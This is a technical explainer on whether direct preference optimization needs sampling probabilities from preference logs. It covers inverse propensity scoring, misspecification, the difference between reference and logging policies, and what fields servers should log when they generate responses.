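# Recording sampling probabilities in preference logs for off-policy alignment training

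## What preference logs contain and how DPO learns from them

A preference log records people's judgments of a language model's answers, usually made while they were using the model. Companies and research groups collect these logs from running services and use them to train later models, often with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a model to favor the answers people chose over the ones they rejected. The earlier model that wrote the logged answers produced some kinds of answer often and others almost never, so the log has the same imbalance. Statisticians have a standard correction for this, but it requires the probability with which the earlier model produced each answer.

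A row in a preference log might come from a user who asks a chatbot whether a landlord may keep a deposit over a scuffed floor. The service shows two answers side by side. One explains ordinary wear and tear, and the other covers the same ground and adds a draft letter to the landlord. The user votes for the one with the letter. The log records the prompt, both answers and the vote, but not how the service sampled the answers, so nobody can tell later whether the draft letter was the model's usual reply or something it would write once in a thousand tries.

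*compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas et al., 2026) describes a French government service where visitors enter any prompt and two of 104 available models answer anonymously. Visitors vote on the conversation or react to single messages before the site reveals the models' names. By February 2026 the service had gathered more than 250,000 votes. Its team lists DPO among the intended uses, though the release terms prohibit training on answers from proprietary models and some others. LMArena (2025), which runs a similar voting site, released about 140,000 conversations with their votes. The key fields it lists are identifiers for the vote and the session, the vote's place in the session, the winner, the conversations, token counts and some topic tags. None of those fields records a temperature, a top-p value or a token probability.

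Other logs hold one answer and one rating. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT as an extra reward signal when it trained an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. Training on votes has grown since. In October 2026, Arena (formerly LMArena) reported post-training image generators on 5 million logged votes combined with rubric-based rewards.

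### How a model draws a response

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Software then turns the logits into probabilities, picks a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. This random sampling is the default for deployed models, according to *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026).

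Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole response is a product. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write it as

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response of $m$ tokens, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before that token. These products get small very fast. A response of 300 tokens, each of which had probability 0.9, has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, and for this reason software normally adds up the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying.

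Temperature changes the probabilities before the draw. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i / T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j / T)},$$

with the sum running over the whole vocabulary. A low temperature piles probability onto the highest-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. The formula breaks down at $T = 0$, and as Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out, software that accepts a temperature of zero usually treats it as an instruction to take the top token every time, which is greedy decoding.

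Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because plain sampling from the models of the time produced incoherent text. They attributed this to tens of thousands of tokens that were individually improbable but together came up too often. Top-k sampling works the same way but keeps a fixed number $k$ of the most probable tokens.

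Hydari and Iqbal give a toy example of a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The table uses these logits and adds a top-p cutoff of 0.95, applied after temperature scaling.

| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 0.5, top-p 0.95 | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.95 | T = 2 | T = 2, top-p 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| look up order | 0.869 | 0.909 | 0.637 | 0.649 | 0.453 | 0.453 |
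| escalate case | 0.087 | 0.091 | 0.202 | 0.206 | 0.255 | 0.255 |
| ask to clarify | 0.043 | 0 | 0.142 | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| deny request | 0.001 | 0 | 0.019 | 0 | 0.079 | 0.079 |

With the same model and the same top-p value, two, three or all four tokens can be sampled, depending on the temperature. *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) explains that top-p works on the distribution after temperature has flattened it, so the set of allowed tokens grows as the temperature rises, whereas top-k keeps the same $k$ tokens at every temperature. Software can also apply top-p before temperature. If it picks the allowed set at temperature 1 and only then applies the temperature of 2, the probability of "deny request" drops from 0.079 to zero.

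The probability of a response therefore depends on both the model and its decoding settings. Here, *policy* means a model together with its decoding settings (temperature, top-p, top-k and any similar rules), treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *logging policy* generated the responses in the log. The *target policy* is the one we want to evaluate or train.

### The Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

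To learn from votes, a training method needs some assumption about how votes come about. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score $r(x, y)$, its reward, and makes the chance of winning a comparison depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2).$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means that the voter prefers $y_1$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are short for $r(x, y_1)$ and $r(x, y_2)$, and $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by one point, the higher-reward response has about a 73% chance. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these chances, so votes can only be used to learn how responses to the same prompt compare. The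 model allows only two outcomes, but LMArena also lets voters declare a tie or call both answers bad, and anyone who trains on that log has to drop such votes or extend the model.

Before DPO, the standard recipe (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF) first fitted a separate reward model to the votes and then trained the language model to score well on it. A penalty kept the language model close to where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective: maximize the expected reward, minus $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another) between the trained policy and a fixed *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The policy that achieves the maximum has a known form,

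$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta} \,/\, Z(x),$$

in which $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But the formula can be solved for the reward:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the language model on the votes directly, without a reward model:

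$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_w - \beta \log \rho_l\big).$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the log, and the sum runs over its $N$ records. Each record contains a prompt $x$, a winning response $y_w$, and a losing response $y_l$. The model being trained is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$. The ratio $\rho_w = \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$ measures how much more likely the winning response is under this model than under the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\rho_l$ is the same ratio for the losing response. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss ties the model to the reference policy.

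Training usually starts from the reference policy, so at first both ratios are 1, the argument of $\sigma$ is 0 and the loss on every record is 0.693. Suppose that after some steps the model gives the winning response in one record twice its reference probability and the losing response half. With $\beta = 0.1$, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$, and the loss on that record falls to 0.626. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. Rafailov and colleagues show from the gradient that the update is largest for records that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

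The logging policy has no term in this formula. It affects training only through $\mathcal{D}$, because it generated the pairs that people voted on. This omission is hard to notice in Rafailov and colleagues' pipeline, because they sample both responses from the reference policy, which is therefore also the logging policy. But they expected people to reuse existing datasets, and they advise using the model that generated the data as the reference when it is available. When it isn't, they train a substitute to imitate the winning responses, which they say helps to mitigate the mismatch between the reference and the model that generated the data. This advice is hard to apply to a log like that of Termignon and colleagues, because each row's two responses typically come from different models, and the next row may involve another two.

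### Why a log is unlike a labeled dataset

A preference log contains feedback only on the responses that were shown, so it can't be used to score every possible response. In an ordinary labeled dataset, the label is enough to score any answer. If a new classifier calls a picture a fox, we can check that against the label even if no earlier classifier ever said "fox". *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) studies the problem in search engines, advertising and recommendation, where a system displays one result and the user either clicks or doesn't. The log then has no feedback on the results the system could have displayed instead. The field calls this *bandit feedback*, after the gambler at a row of slot machines who learns only what the chosen machine pays.

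Such a log is, in their words, "biased" and "incomplete". It over-represents whatever the logging policy favored and has no feedback on anything else. A vote between two answers carries a little more information than a click on one, since it ranks them, but it gives no feedback on any third answer the model could have given. Waiting for the same prompt to recur with different answers doesn't help much either. Stanford AIMS Lab reports that prompts in its *Arena 140K*, which repackages the LMArena release, are almost never reused across pairs of models.

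The straightforward solution is an A/B test, which means deploying the new model to some users and collecting fresh feedback. This takes time and exposes people to a model nobody has vetted on real traffic. Reweighting the old log is faster and avoids that exposure.

### Propensities and inverse propensity scoring

The *propensity* of a logged response is the probability with which the logging policy produced it, given everything the policy was conditioned on. This includes the user's last message, hidden instructions, retrieved documents and all earlier turns of the conversation. On the LMArena site, for instance, a user can continue the conversation after voting. The site then draws two new models and gives both the answer that won the previous round. About 30% of the votes in the release come from such later rounds, where the propensity depends on text that a different model wrote.

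The *importance weight* of a response is the probability the target policy gives it, divided by its propensity. A weight of 3 means that the target policy would produce the response three times as often as the logging policy did. Write $\pi_{\text{log}}$ for the logging policy, $\pi_{\text{tgt}}$ for the target policy and $r(x, y)$ now for the observed outcome, 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down. The average outcome the target policy would earn is

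$$V(\pi_{\text{tgt}}) = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)\, r(x, y)$$

$$= \mathbb{E}_x \sum_y \pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y \mid x)}\, r(x, y).$$

The second line only multiplies and divides by the same number, but it turns an average over responses nobody has collected into an average over responses that are sitting in the log. With $n$ records it gives the estimate known as *inverse propensity scoring* (IPS):

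$$\hat{V}_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\pi_{\text{tgt}}(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(y_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i.$$

The division requires the *support* of the logging policy, the set of responses to which it gives a probability above zero, to include every response the target policy might produce. Top-p sampling can easily violate this requirement because it gives some tokens a probability of exactly zero.

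Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers. The logging policy gives A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. Users approve of A half the time and of B 80% of the time. The target policy would give each answer half the time, so its true approval rate is $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.65$. A log of 1,000 records with exactly these proportions looks like this:

| Answer | Records | Approvals | Importance weight | Weighted approvals |
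|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 250 |
| B | 100 | 80 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 | | 650 |

The raw average, 0.53, is the old policy's approval rate and is far too low for the new one. IPS gives the correct value, 650/1,000 = 0.65. However, more than half of the weighted total comes from 80 approvals of B, each of which moves the estimate nine times as far as an approval of A. In a real log of this size, the number of B's and of their approvals would vary by chance, and the estimate would vary widely as a result. Counterfactual risk minimization, the training method that Swaminathan and Joachims built on IPS, penalizes a policy for that kind of instability. For votes between two responses, a version of IPS weights the pair instead of the single answer.

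Correcting with the wrong propensities can make an estimate worse than leaving it uncorrected. Suppose each answer is a single token, and at temperature 1 the model gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2. The service ran at a temperature of about 0.63, which changes these probabilities to the 0.9 and 0.1 in the example. An analyst who has the model but no record of the temperature might well compute the weights from 0.8 and 0.2. The weights would then be 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, giving an estimate of 0.48, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected average.

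When data lacks propensities, analysts sometimes estimate them afterward. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) did so for a deployed health coach by fitting a statistical model that predicted the coach's choice of tool and style from features of the turn and the user. Estimating the probability of a whole paragraph of free text is much harder.

The designer of a preference log must therefore decide whether to record, with each response, the policy that generated it, the temperature and the sampling probabilities. The A/B example is a reason to record all three, but it is about estimating how a policy would have performed, and the DPO loss does not include a propensity term.

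## Deciding whether DPO needs the sampling probabilities

IPS corrects an average over responses for the proportions in which the old policy produced them, whereas DPO learns how voters choose between two given responses. If a voter compares two responses about a scuffed floor, one of them a draft letter, their choice doesn't depend on how often the old policy writes such letters. So DPO may be able to ignore the proportions, depending mainly on whether the trained model can represent the voters' preferences. If no setting of its parameters can do so, the model is *misspecified*, and the proportions affect what DPO learns.

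### The case for leaving propensities out

*Covariate shift* occurs when the inputs in the training data follow a different distribution from the inputs of interest, but the label depends on the input in the same way in both. Here the input is a prompt with two responses, and the label is the vote. The logging policy determines which inputs the log contains, but it doesn't affect how people vote on a given pair.

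If a prompt has three possible responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0, then under the Bradley-Terry model voters prefer response 2 to response 1 in 73% of comparisons, response 1 to response 3 in 73%, and response 2 to response 3 in 88%. The trained model's *implicit reward* for a response is $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the DPO loss, up to a constant. If the model can give the responses any implicit rewards and votes are unlimited, the loss on each type of pair is lowest when the model predicts the true share of votes. The rewards 1, 2 and 0 achieve this for all three types at once. Changing how often each pair appears therefore changes its weight in the total loss but not where the minimum is.

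The log doesn't need to include every pair. Comparisons of 1 with 3 and of 2 with 3 are enough, because they also fix the difference between 1 and 2. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the optimum can be independent of the sampling distribution when the Bradley-Terry model holds.

The argument against weights is stronger for real logs, which are finite. Without weights, DPO is a maximum likelihood method, meaning it picks the parameters that make the recorded votes most probable. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove that when the model is well specified, maximum likelihood has the lowest possible worst-case error under covariate shift, up to a constant factor. Logistic regression, the statistical form of the DPO loss, is one of their worked examples. They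 also show that weighting the likelihood is less efficient in this setting. The main theorem assumes that the loss has a single minimum, which isn't generally true for large neural networks, so it supports unweighted DPO only by analogy.

In the example with three responses, weights can make an estimate less precise. A log might contain 10,000 *mixed pairs*, meaning pairs of two different responses, of which 98% compare 1 with 3 and about 1% each compare 1 with 2 and 2 with 3. A model that can represent all three rewards estimates the difference in reward between responses 1 and 3 with a standard error of 0.023. If the trainer reweights the log so that each type of pair counts equally, the standard error rises to 0.10, because about 200 votes now make up two thirds of the loss. Discarding 95% of the log would raise this standard error by about as much.

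Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is becoming more relevant because large models are so expressive. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) describes another reason to doubt the value of weights. Researchers who weighted the training examples of neural classifiers saw an effect early in training, but it faded once the network had separated the classes. A model that has fitted every example has little loss left to reweight. However, a DPO model that fitted every vote would also have fitted the voters' mistakes, so its close fit would be a poor reason to trust it.

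### When the model can't express the true rewards

Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, reject the premise that a language model can represent any preferences. A model has far fewer parameters than there are combinations of prompt and response, so changing its answer to one prompt also changes its answers to others. The implicit rewards it can express are a small subset of all possible reward functions. Call this subset $\mathcal{R}$. They show that with unlimited votes DPO finds

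$$r_{\text{DPO}} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{x, y, y'} n_{x,y,y'}\; d_{\text{KL}}\big(p^*_{x,y,y'} \,\|\, p^r_{x,y,y'}\big).$$

Here $n_{x,y,y'}$ is the number of times the log compares responses $y$ and $y'$ to prompt $x$, $p^*$ is the true probability that a voter prefers $y$, $p^r$ is the probability that reward function $r$ predicts, and $d_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between $p^*$ and $p^r$. DPO projects the true reward onto the set of rewards that the model can express, and the pair counts determine the direction of the projection. If the true reward is in the set, every divergence can be zero, so the counts don't affect the solution. Otherwise the model has to get some pairs wrong, and these will be the ones that the log rarely contains.

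Their example keeps the three responses with rewards 1, 2 and 0 but gives the policy a single parameter $\theta$. Its probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. Raising response 1 relative to response 3 therefore lowers response 2 by the same factor. The expressible rewards are $(a, -a, 0)$ with $a = \beta\theta$, and no value of $a$ yields the true ones. A negative $a$ at least puts response 2 first, as it should be. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

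$$2 n_{12}\,[\sigma(2a) - \sigma(-1)] + n_{13}\,[\sigma(a) - \sigma(1)] + n_{23}\,[\sigma(a) - \sigma(-2)] = 0.$$

Each bracket is the predicted share of votes minus the true share. Comparisons of 1 with 2 alone would give $a = -0.5$, those of 2 with 3 would give $a = -2$, and those of 1 with 3 would give $a = 1$. The solution is a compromise between the three, so it depends on the counts. The table gives the solution for logging policies that produce response 2 with different frequencies and split the rest equally between 1 and 3.

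| How often the logging policy produces response 2 | Mixed pairs that compare 1 with 3 | Fitted a | Response ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | 33% | −0.43 | 2 |
| 20% | 50% | −0.22 | 2 |
| 12% | 65% | 0.00 | tie |
| 5% | 83% | 0.38 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 98% | 0.91 | 1 |

The order reverses once response 2 makes up less than about 12% of the log, so a response doesn't have to be rare for this to happen. In the last row, DPO predicts that voters prefer response 1 to response 2 in 86% of comparisons, but they do so in only 27%. With $\beta = 1$, the resulting policy produces response 2 10% of the time and has an average reward of 0.85, less than the 1.00 of the uniform policy it started from. Equal counts would have given an average of 1.17. The calculation assumes unlimited votes and an exact minimum, so neither noisy votes nor poor optimization can explain the result.

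We can use propensities to fix this by multiplying the loss on each pair by the importance weights of its two responses, which imitates a log from the uniform policy. Responses 1 and 3 each get a weight of $0.333/0.4975 \approx 0.67$, and response 2 gets $0.333/0.005 \approx 66.7$. A comparison that involves response 2 then counts 99.5 times as much as one that doesn't. This exactly offsets the shortage of such comparisons, and $a$ returns to −0.43. With 10,000 mixed pairs, the standard error of $a$ is about 0.07, which is five times that of a log of the same size with equal counts but still easily small enough to get the order right. With 1,000 mixed pairs, the standard error is about 0.23, and the order would occasionally be wrong.

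The value −0.43 comes from the uniform policy's proportions, and it is no more correct than the compromise that other target proportions would produce. Gopalan and colleagues also derive the solution of two-stage RLHF for large $\beta$, and in this example their formula gives $a = -0.5$. Someone who reweights a log for a misspecified model is choosing which comparisons the model should get right. Comparisons between responses that the new model will produce are a sensible choice, and weighted losses can target them. Ge and colleagues also prove that weighted maximum likelihood is minimax optimal under certain worst-case forms of misspecification, provided that the weights are bounded.

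Real language models are less rigid than this one, and most could easily fit three answers to one prompt. The conflict is more likely to arise across prompts, for example if a model learns to add draft letters to all its answers when people like them in legal questions and dislike them in others. Gopalan and colleagues offer some evidence that misspecification matters at scale. Their AuxDPO method uses no propensities. It adds an adjustable reward term for each logged response, restricted to directions that wouldn't change the RLHF solution. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions. The base model scored 25.4%, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. Both methods used the same pairs, so we can't tell from this result how much of DPO's shortfall came from pair frequencies.

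### When voters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model

Even a model that can produce any distribution over responses is misspecified if no set of rewards explains the votes. Chen and colleagues study this case for a log in which both responses come independently from one logging policy. Let $\mu_j$ be the probability of response $j$ under that policy and $P_{ij}$ the true probability that voters prefer $i$ to $j$. DPO's fitted rewards satisfy

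$$\sum_j \mu_j P_{ij} = \sum_j \mu_j\, \sigma(r_i - r_j) \quad \text{for every response } i.$$

The left side is the average win rate of response $i$ against responses sampled from the logging policy, and the right side is the model's prediction of that rate. Since the right side increases with $r_i$, DPO ranks responses by this win rate.

If the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, the same rewards solve these equations for any logging policy. But suppose voters prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 to 1, each in 70% of comparisons. Such a cycle can appear when voters care about different qualities. If the logging policy produces response 2 in 80% of cases and the others in 10% each, the average win rates of responses 1, 2 and 3 are 0.64, 0.50 and 0.36, and DPO ranks response 1 first. Response 2 would rank first if the policy mostly produced response 3, and response 3 would rank first if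 it mostly produced response 1. Chen and colleagues call the independence from sampling "fragile" because it requires the Bradley-Terry model.

It isn't clear how common such cycles are. Chen and colleagues built preference tables for 7,497 prompts, with four responses each, from the HelpSteer dataset, in which people scored responses on attributes such as correctness and verbosity. They generated the preferences by picking a random attribute for each pair of responses and comparing the scores on it. Of the resulting tables, 118 contained a cycle, but that figure depends on the procedure and doesn't measure how often human votes form cycles. Cycles are also only the most visible violation, since votes without cycles can still fit no set of Bradley-Terry rewards.

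Switching to a different loss can remove the independence as well. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, to reduce overfitting. According to Chen and colleagues, its solution for a prompt is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{w(y)/\beta},$$

where $w(y)$ is the average win rate of $y$ against the logging policy. This win rate changes with the logging policy even when the Bradley-Terry model holds perfectly, so anyone who trains with IPO should care about the propensities in every case.

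### The reference policy and the logging policy

In the IPO formula, the reference and logging policies have separate roles. The reference policy multiplies the result, so it is the baseline that training adjusts. The logging policy affects only the win rates, by setting how much each comparison counts. DPO has the same structure, with a fitted reward in place of the win rate. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) also treats the two policies and the loss function as separate design choices.

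Training code already computes the reference policy's probability of every logged response, so it is easy to mistake this for the sampling probability. The two are the same only if the reference policy generated the log under the same decoding settings. Otherwise, the importance weights must use the sampling probability, and substituting it for the reference probability in the DPO loss would change which policy the loss keeps the model close to.

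The reference policy matters even when the fitted rewards are perfect. Suppose two responses have rewards that differ by 1, with $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy produces each of them half the time, the trained policy produces the better one 73% of the time. If the reference policy produces the better one only 10% of the time, the trained policy produces it 23% of the time, even though it has learned the same preference. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, DPO's implicit choices describe how the policy reweights responses relative to the reference, not which response it will produce most often.

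When the model that produced a log is unknown, Rafailov and colleagues advise training the reference, which anchors the trained policy, to imitate the winning responses. In theory this substitute doesn't have to match the logging policy, because they prove that, under mild assumptions, any given reference can express all rewards compatible with the Bradley-Terry model if the trained policy is unrestricted. But a reference trained on the winners already reflects some of the preference, which DPO then counts again. Suppose that A and B meet in every pair of a log and that B wins 73% of the time. The logging policy produced them equally often, but the substitute produces B 73% of the time. DPO with $\beta = 1$ then raises B to 88%, compared with 73% if the logging policy had been the reference. Because the substitute favors winners, its probabilities are also poor estimates of the logging policy's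 sampling probabilities.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, reach a more worrying conclusion about substitutes. They bound the difference between the best achievable expected reward and the one DPO achieves by

$$O\!\left( e^{-c/\beta} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{\frac{v}{n}} + \left\| \frac{\hat{\pi}_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} - 1 \right\| \right).$$

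The first term comes from staying close to the reference, where $c$ is a lower bound on the reward gap between the best response and the runner-up. The second comes from having only $n$ votes to train a policy class of complexity $v$. The third measures how far the reference used in training, $\hat{\pi}_{\text{ref}}$, is from the true one. It is first order in this discrepancy, so halving the discrepancy halves the term, but collecting more votes doesn't reduce it.

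Whether the third term describes a real error depends on which rewards the trained model can express. The paper defines the true reference as the policy that generated the responses, so one symbol stands for both the anchor and the logging policy. The proof assumes that the model can express the true reward relative to that policy. Replacing the reference changes the set of rewards that the model can express, which may then not include the true one.

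With an unrestricted policy, DPO can still express the true reward and learns it from enough votes. The substitute then only changes the reference policy that the KL penalty pulls toward, which does less harm as $\beta$ decreases. In the two-response example, lowering $\beta$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the better response from 23% to more than 99.9%, despite the unfavorable reference.

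The one-parameter policy behaves differently. Suppose the true rewards are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which it can express exactly with a uniform reference. Let $\beta = 1$ and replace the reference with one that gives the three responses probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The expressible rewards become $(\theta + 0.69, -\theta, 0)$. Matching the first reward requires $\theta = -1.19$ and matching the second requires $\theta = -0.5$, so DPO has to compromise again, and the result again depends on the pair frequencies. For a restricted model, then, using the wrong reference is an error and can create the misspecification that makes propensities necessary. Xu and colleagues state that a constant discrepancy in the reference can leave a constant loss of performance. That can be true of restricted models, but for an unrestricted one the loss disappears as $\beta$ shrinks and votes accumulate.

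The bound is a poor guide to how large the loss would be in practice. Its full version divides every term by the smallest probability that either reference gives to any response. For a response as improbable as the 300-token example, this would multiply the bound by about $5 \times 10^{13}$. Xu and colleagues also compared DPO with their own method, which combines importance weights with a model of the votes, on summaries of Reddit posts. The reference model was trained on a filtered part of the data, and their method clearly beat DPO. They think that the mismatched reference probably contributed, but the comparison changes only the training method, not the reference, so it can't show whether it did.

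### Which comparisons the log must contain

Everything so far assumes that the log contains the relevant comparisons. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a case where it almost certainly doesn't. There are two responses, with rewards 1 and 0.5, and the reference policy, which also generates the log, hardly ever produces the better one. Suppose $\beta = 0.025$ and the better response appears once in 22,000 samples. The policy that maximizes DPO's underlying objective would then produce it more than 99.9% of the time. But a log of 1,000 pairs has a 91% chance of not containing the better response. In that case, each pair compares the worse response with itself, all policies have the same loss, and DPO can return the reference policy.

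*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that when the logging policy gives some response a probability of zero, the RLHF solution is not the only policy that minimizes the DPO loss. Weighting the logged data can't fix this, because those responses were never sampled.

Having every response in the log isn't enough either. One common coverage condition caps the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference policy. Gopalan and colleagues point out that their example satisfies this condition with a cap of three, because the reference policy is uniform, and DPO still reverses the order. But a log drawn from that uniform policy would contain equal numbers of the three mixed pairs, and the reversal wouldn't happen. The reversal requires a log from another source, as is usual when a company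 reuses old votes.

Coverage also limits precision when the model is well specified. In the log of 10,000 mixed pairs, the standard error for the difference between responses 1 and 2 is 0.18, eight times that for 1 and 3. With reweighting it is about 0.19, and only more votes on response 2 would reduce it. More generally, Ge and colleagues' error bound is largest when the target depends on differences that the training data barely measures. Votes on evenly matched pairs are also more informative. Near the true rewards, a vote on a pair that splits 50–50 carries more than twice as much information about the reward difference as a vote on one that splits 88–12.

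Chen and colleagues find that filling the log with strong responses has both a benefit and a drawback for IPO. When one response beats every other, some sampling distribution will always make IPO rank it first, and the distributions in their proof favor the preferred responses. But under certain preference structures, sampling that favors the top responses also widens the gaps between them, making the trained policy less varied. They prove a similar but weaker result for DPO.

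### A checklist for training on a log

1. Look for comparisons that involve the kinds of response the new model should give. If there are few or none, collect some, since weights can't supply the missing votes.
2. Check which loss the training uses. With IPO, the logging policy affects the result even under ideal conditions. With DPO, continue down the list.
3. Compare the logging policy with the policy whose responses matter. If the importance weights are all close to 1, using them will change little.
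4. Look for signs that the votes don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, such as cycles or groups of voters who consistently disagree.
5. Train without weights first, and hold some votes back. Then compare predicted and actual vote shares separately for pairs with common and with rare responses. In the three-response example, a prediction of 86% against an actual share of 27% would reveal the problem immediately. Sorting the pairs this way takes propensities, or at least a rough idea of which responses were rare.
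6. If the predictions hold up on the rare pairs, leave the weights out and keep the lower variance. If they are clearly off, and there are enough rare pairs to estimate from, try a weighted loss and see whether it predicts those held-out votes better.
7. Choose the reference policy for its merits as an anchor, and record it separately from the logging policy. If it is a substitute, repeat the fifth check after changing it, because a restricted model may fit the votes with one reference and fail with another.

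## Recording the right probabilities when a response is generated

An analyst needs propensities to compare a logging policy with another policy or to find out which logged responses were rare. A server has these numbers in memory while it generates a response, because it uses them to draw each token, but it discards them unless it is configured to save them. Reconstructing them later requires the same model, context and decoding settings, and even then the result won't match exactly.

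### A record layout

The table lists what to save for one response. A vote between two responses needs two of these records plus the vote itself.

| Field | What to save | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Key and time | An identifier shared with the later vote | Joining the vote to the right response |
| Model | Exact checkpoint, any adapter, numerical precision, engine version | Grouping records by policy, recomputing probabilities |
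| Context | Token IDs of everything the model read, including the system prompt, earlier turns, retrieved documents and tool results | Scoring the response under another policy |
| Decoding settings | Every setting in force, and the order in which the software applies them | Reproducing the sampling distribution, finding tokens it excluded |
| Response | Token IDs, including hidden reasoning and the end marker, and why generation stopped | Scoring the exact sequence that the model produced |
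| Probabilities | The log-probability of each sampled token, after all decoding settings | Computing importance weights |
| Selection | Candidates and their scores, retries, filters, edits and the text on the user's screen | Correcting for steps between sampling and display |

Much of this is easy to get. vLLM, an open-source inference engine (software that runs a model to generate text), returns the token IDs, the reason generation stopped, the adapter and, on request, token log-probabilities.

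The log should record the decoding settings that the server actually used, because a request usually specifies only a few of them. nm-vllm's *Sampling Parameters*, which documents a variant of vLLM, lists many settings besides temperature, top-p and top-k, including three penalties on repeated tokens, a minimum length, and custom functions that can change any token's score. The current version of vLLM accepts such functions only when the server starts, so a log of request parameters would miss them.

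A log needs the token IDs as well as the text, because several token sequences can spell the same text. A model might write "scuffed" as "scuff" and "ed", while the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, would split the finished word into "sc" and "uffed". The two sequences have different probabilities. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, therefore recommend passing token IDs to the training software. In *T1* (2026), which describes training agents to work in a computer terminal, re-tokenized copies likewise never enter the training data.

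### Logging at the point of decision

Web companies faced this problem before chatbot developers did. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird et al., 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which chose news stories for the MSN homepage, among other uses. Each record held the context, the chosen action, the policy's probability of choosing it, and a reward such as a click. The service saved the first three when it made the decision and used a key to add the reward later. At MSN, it waited ten minutes before passing any record on for training. Without a uniform wait, stories that attract quick clicks would have looked better than they were.

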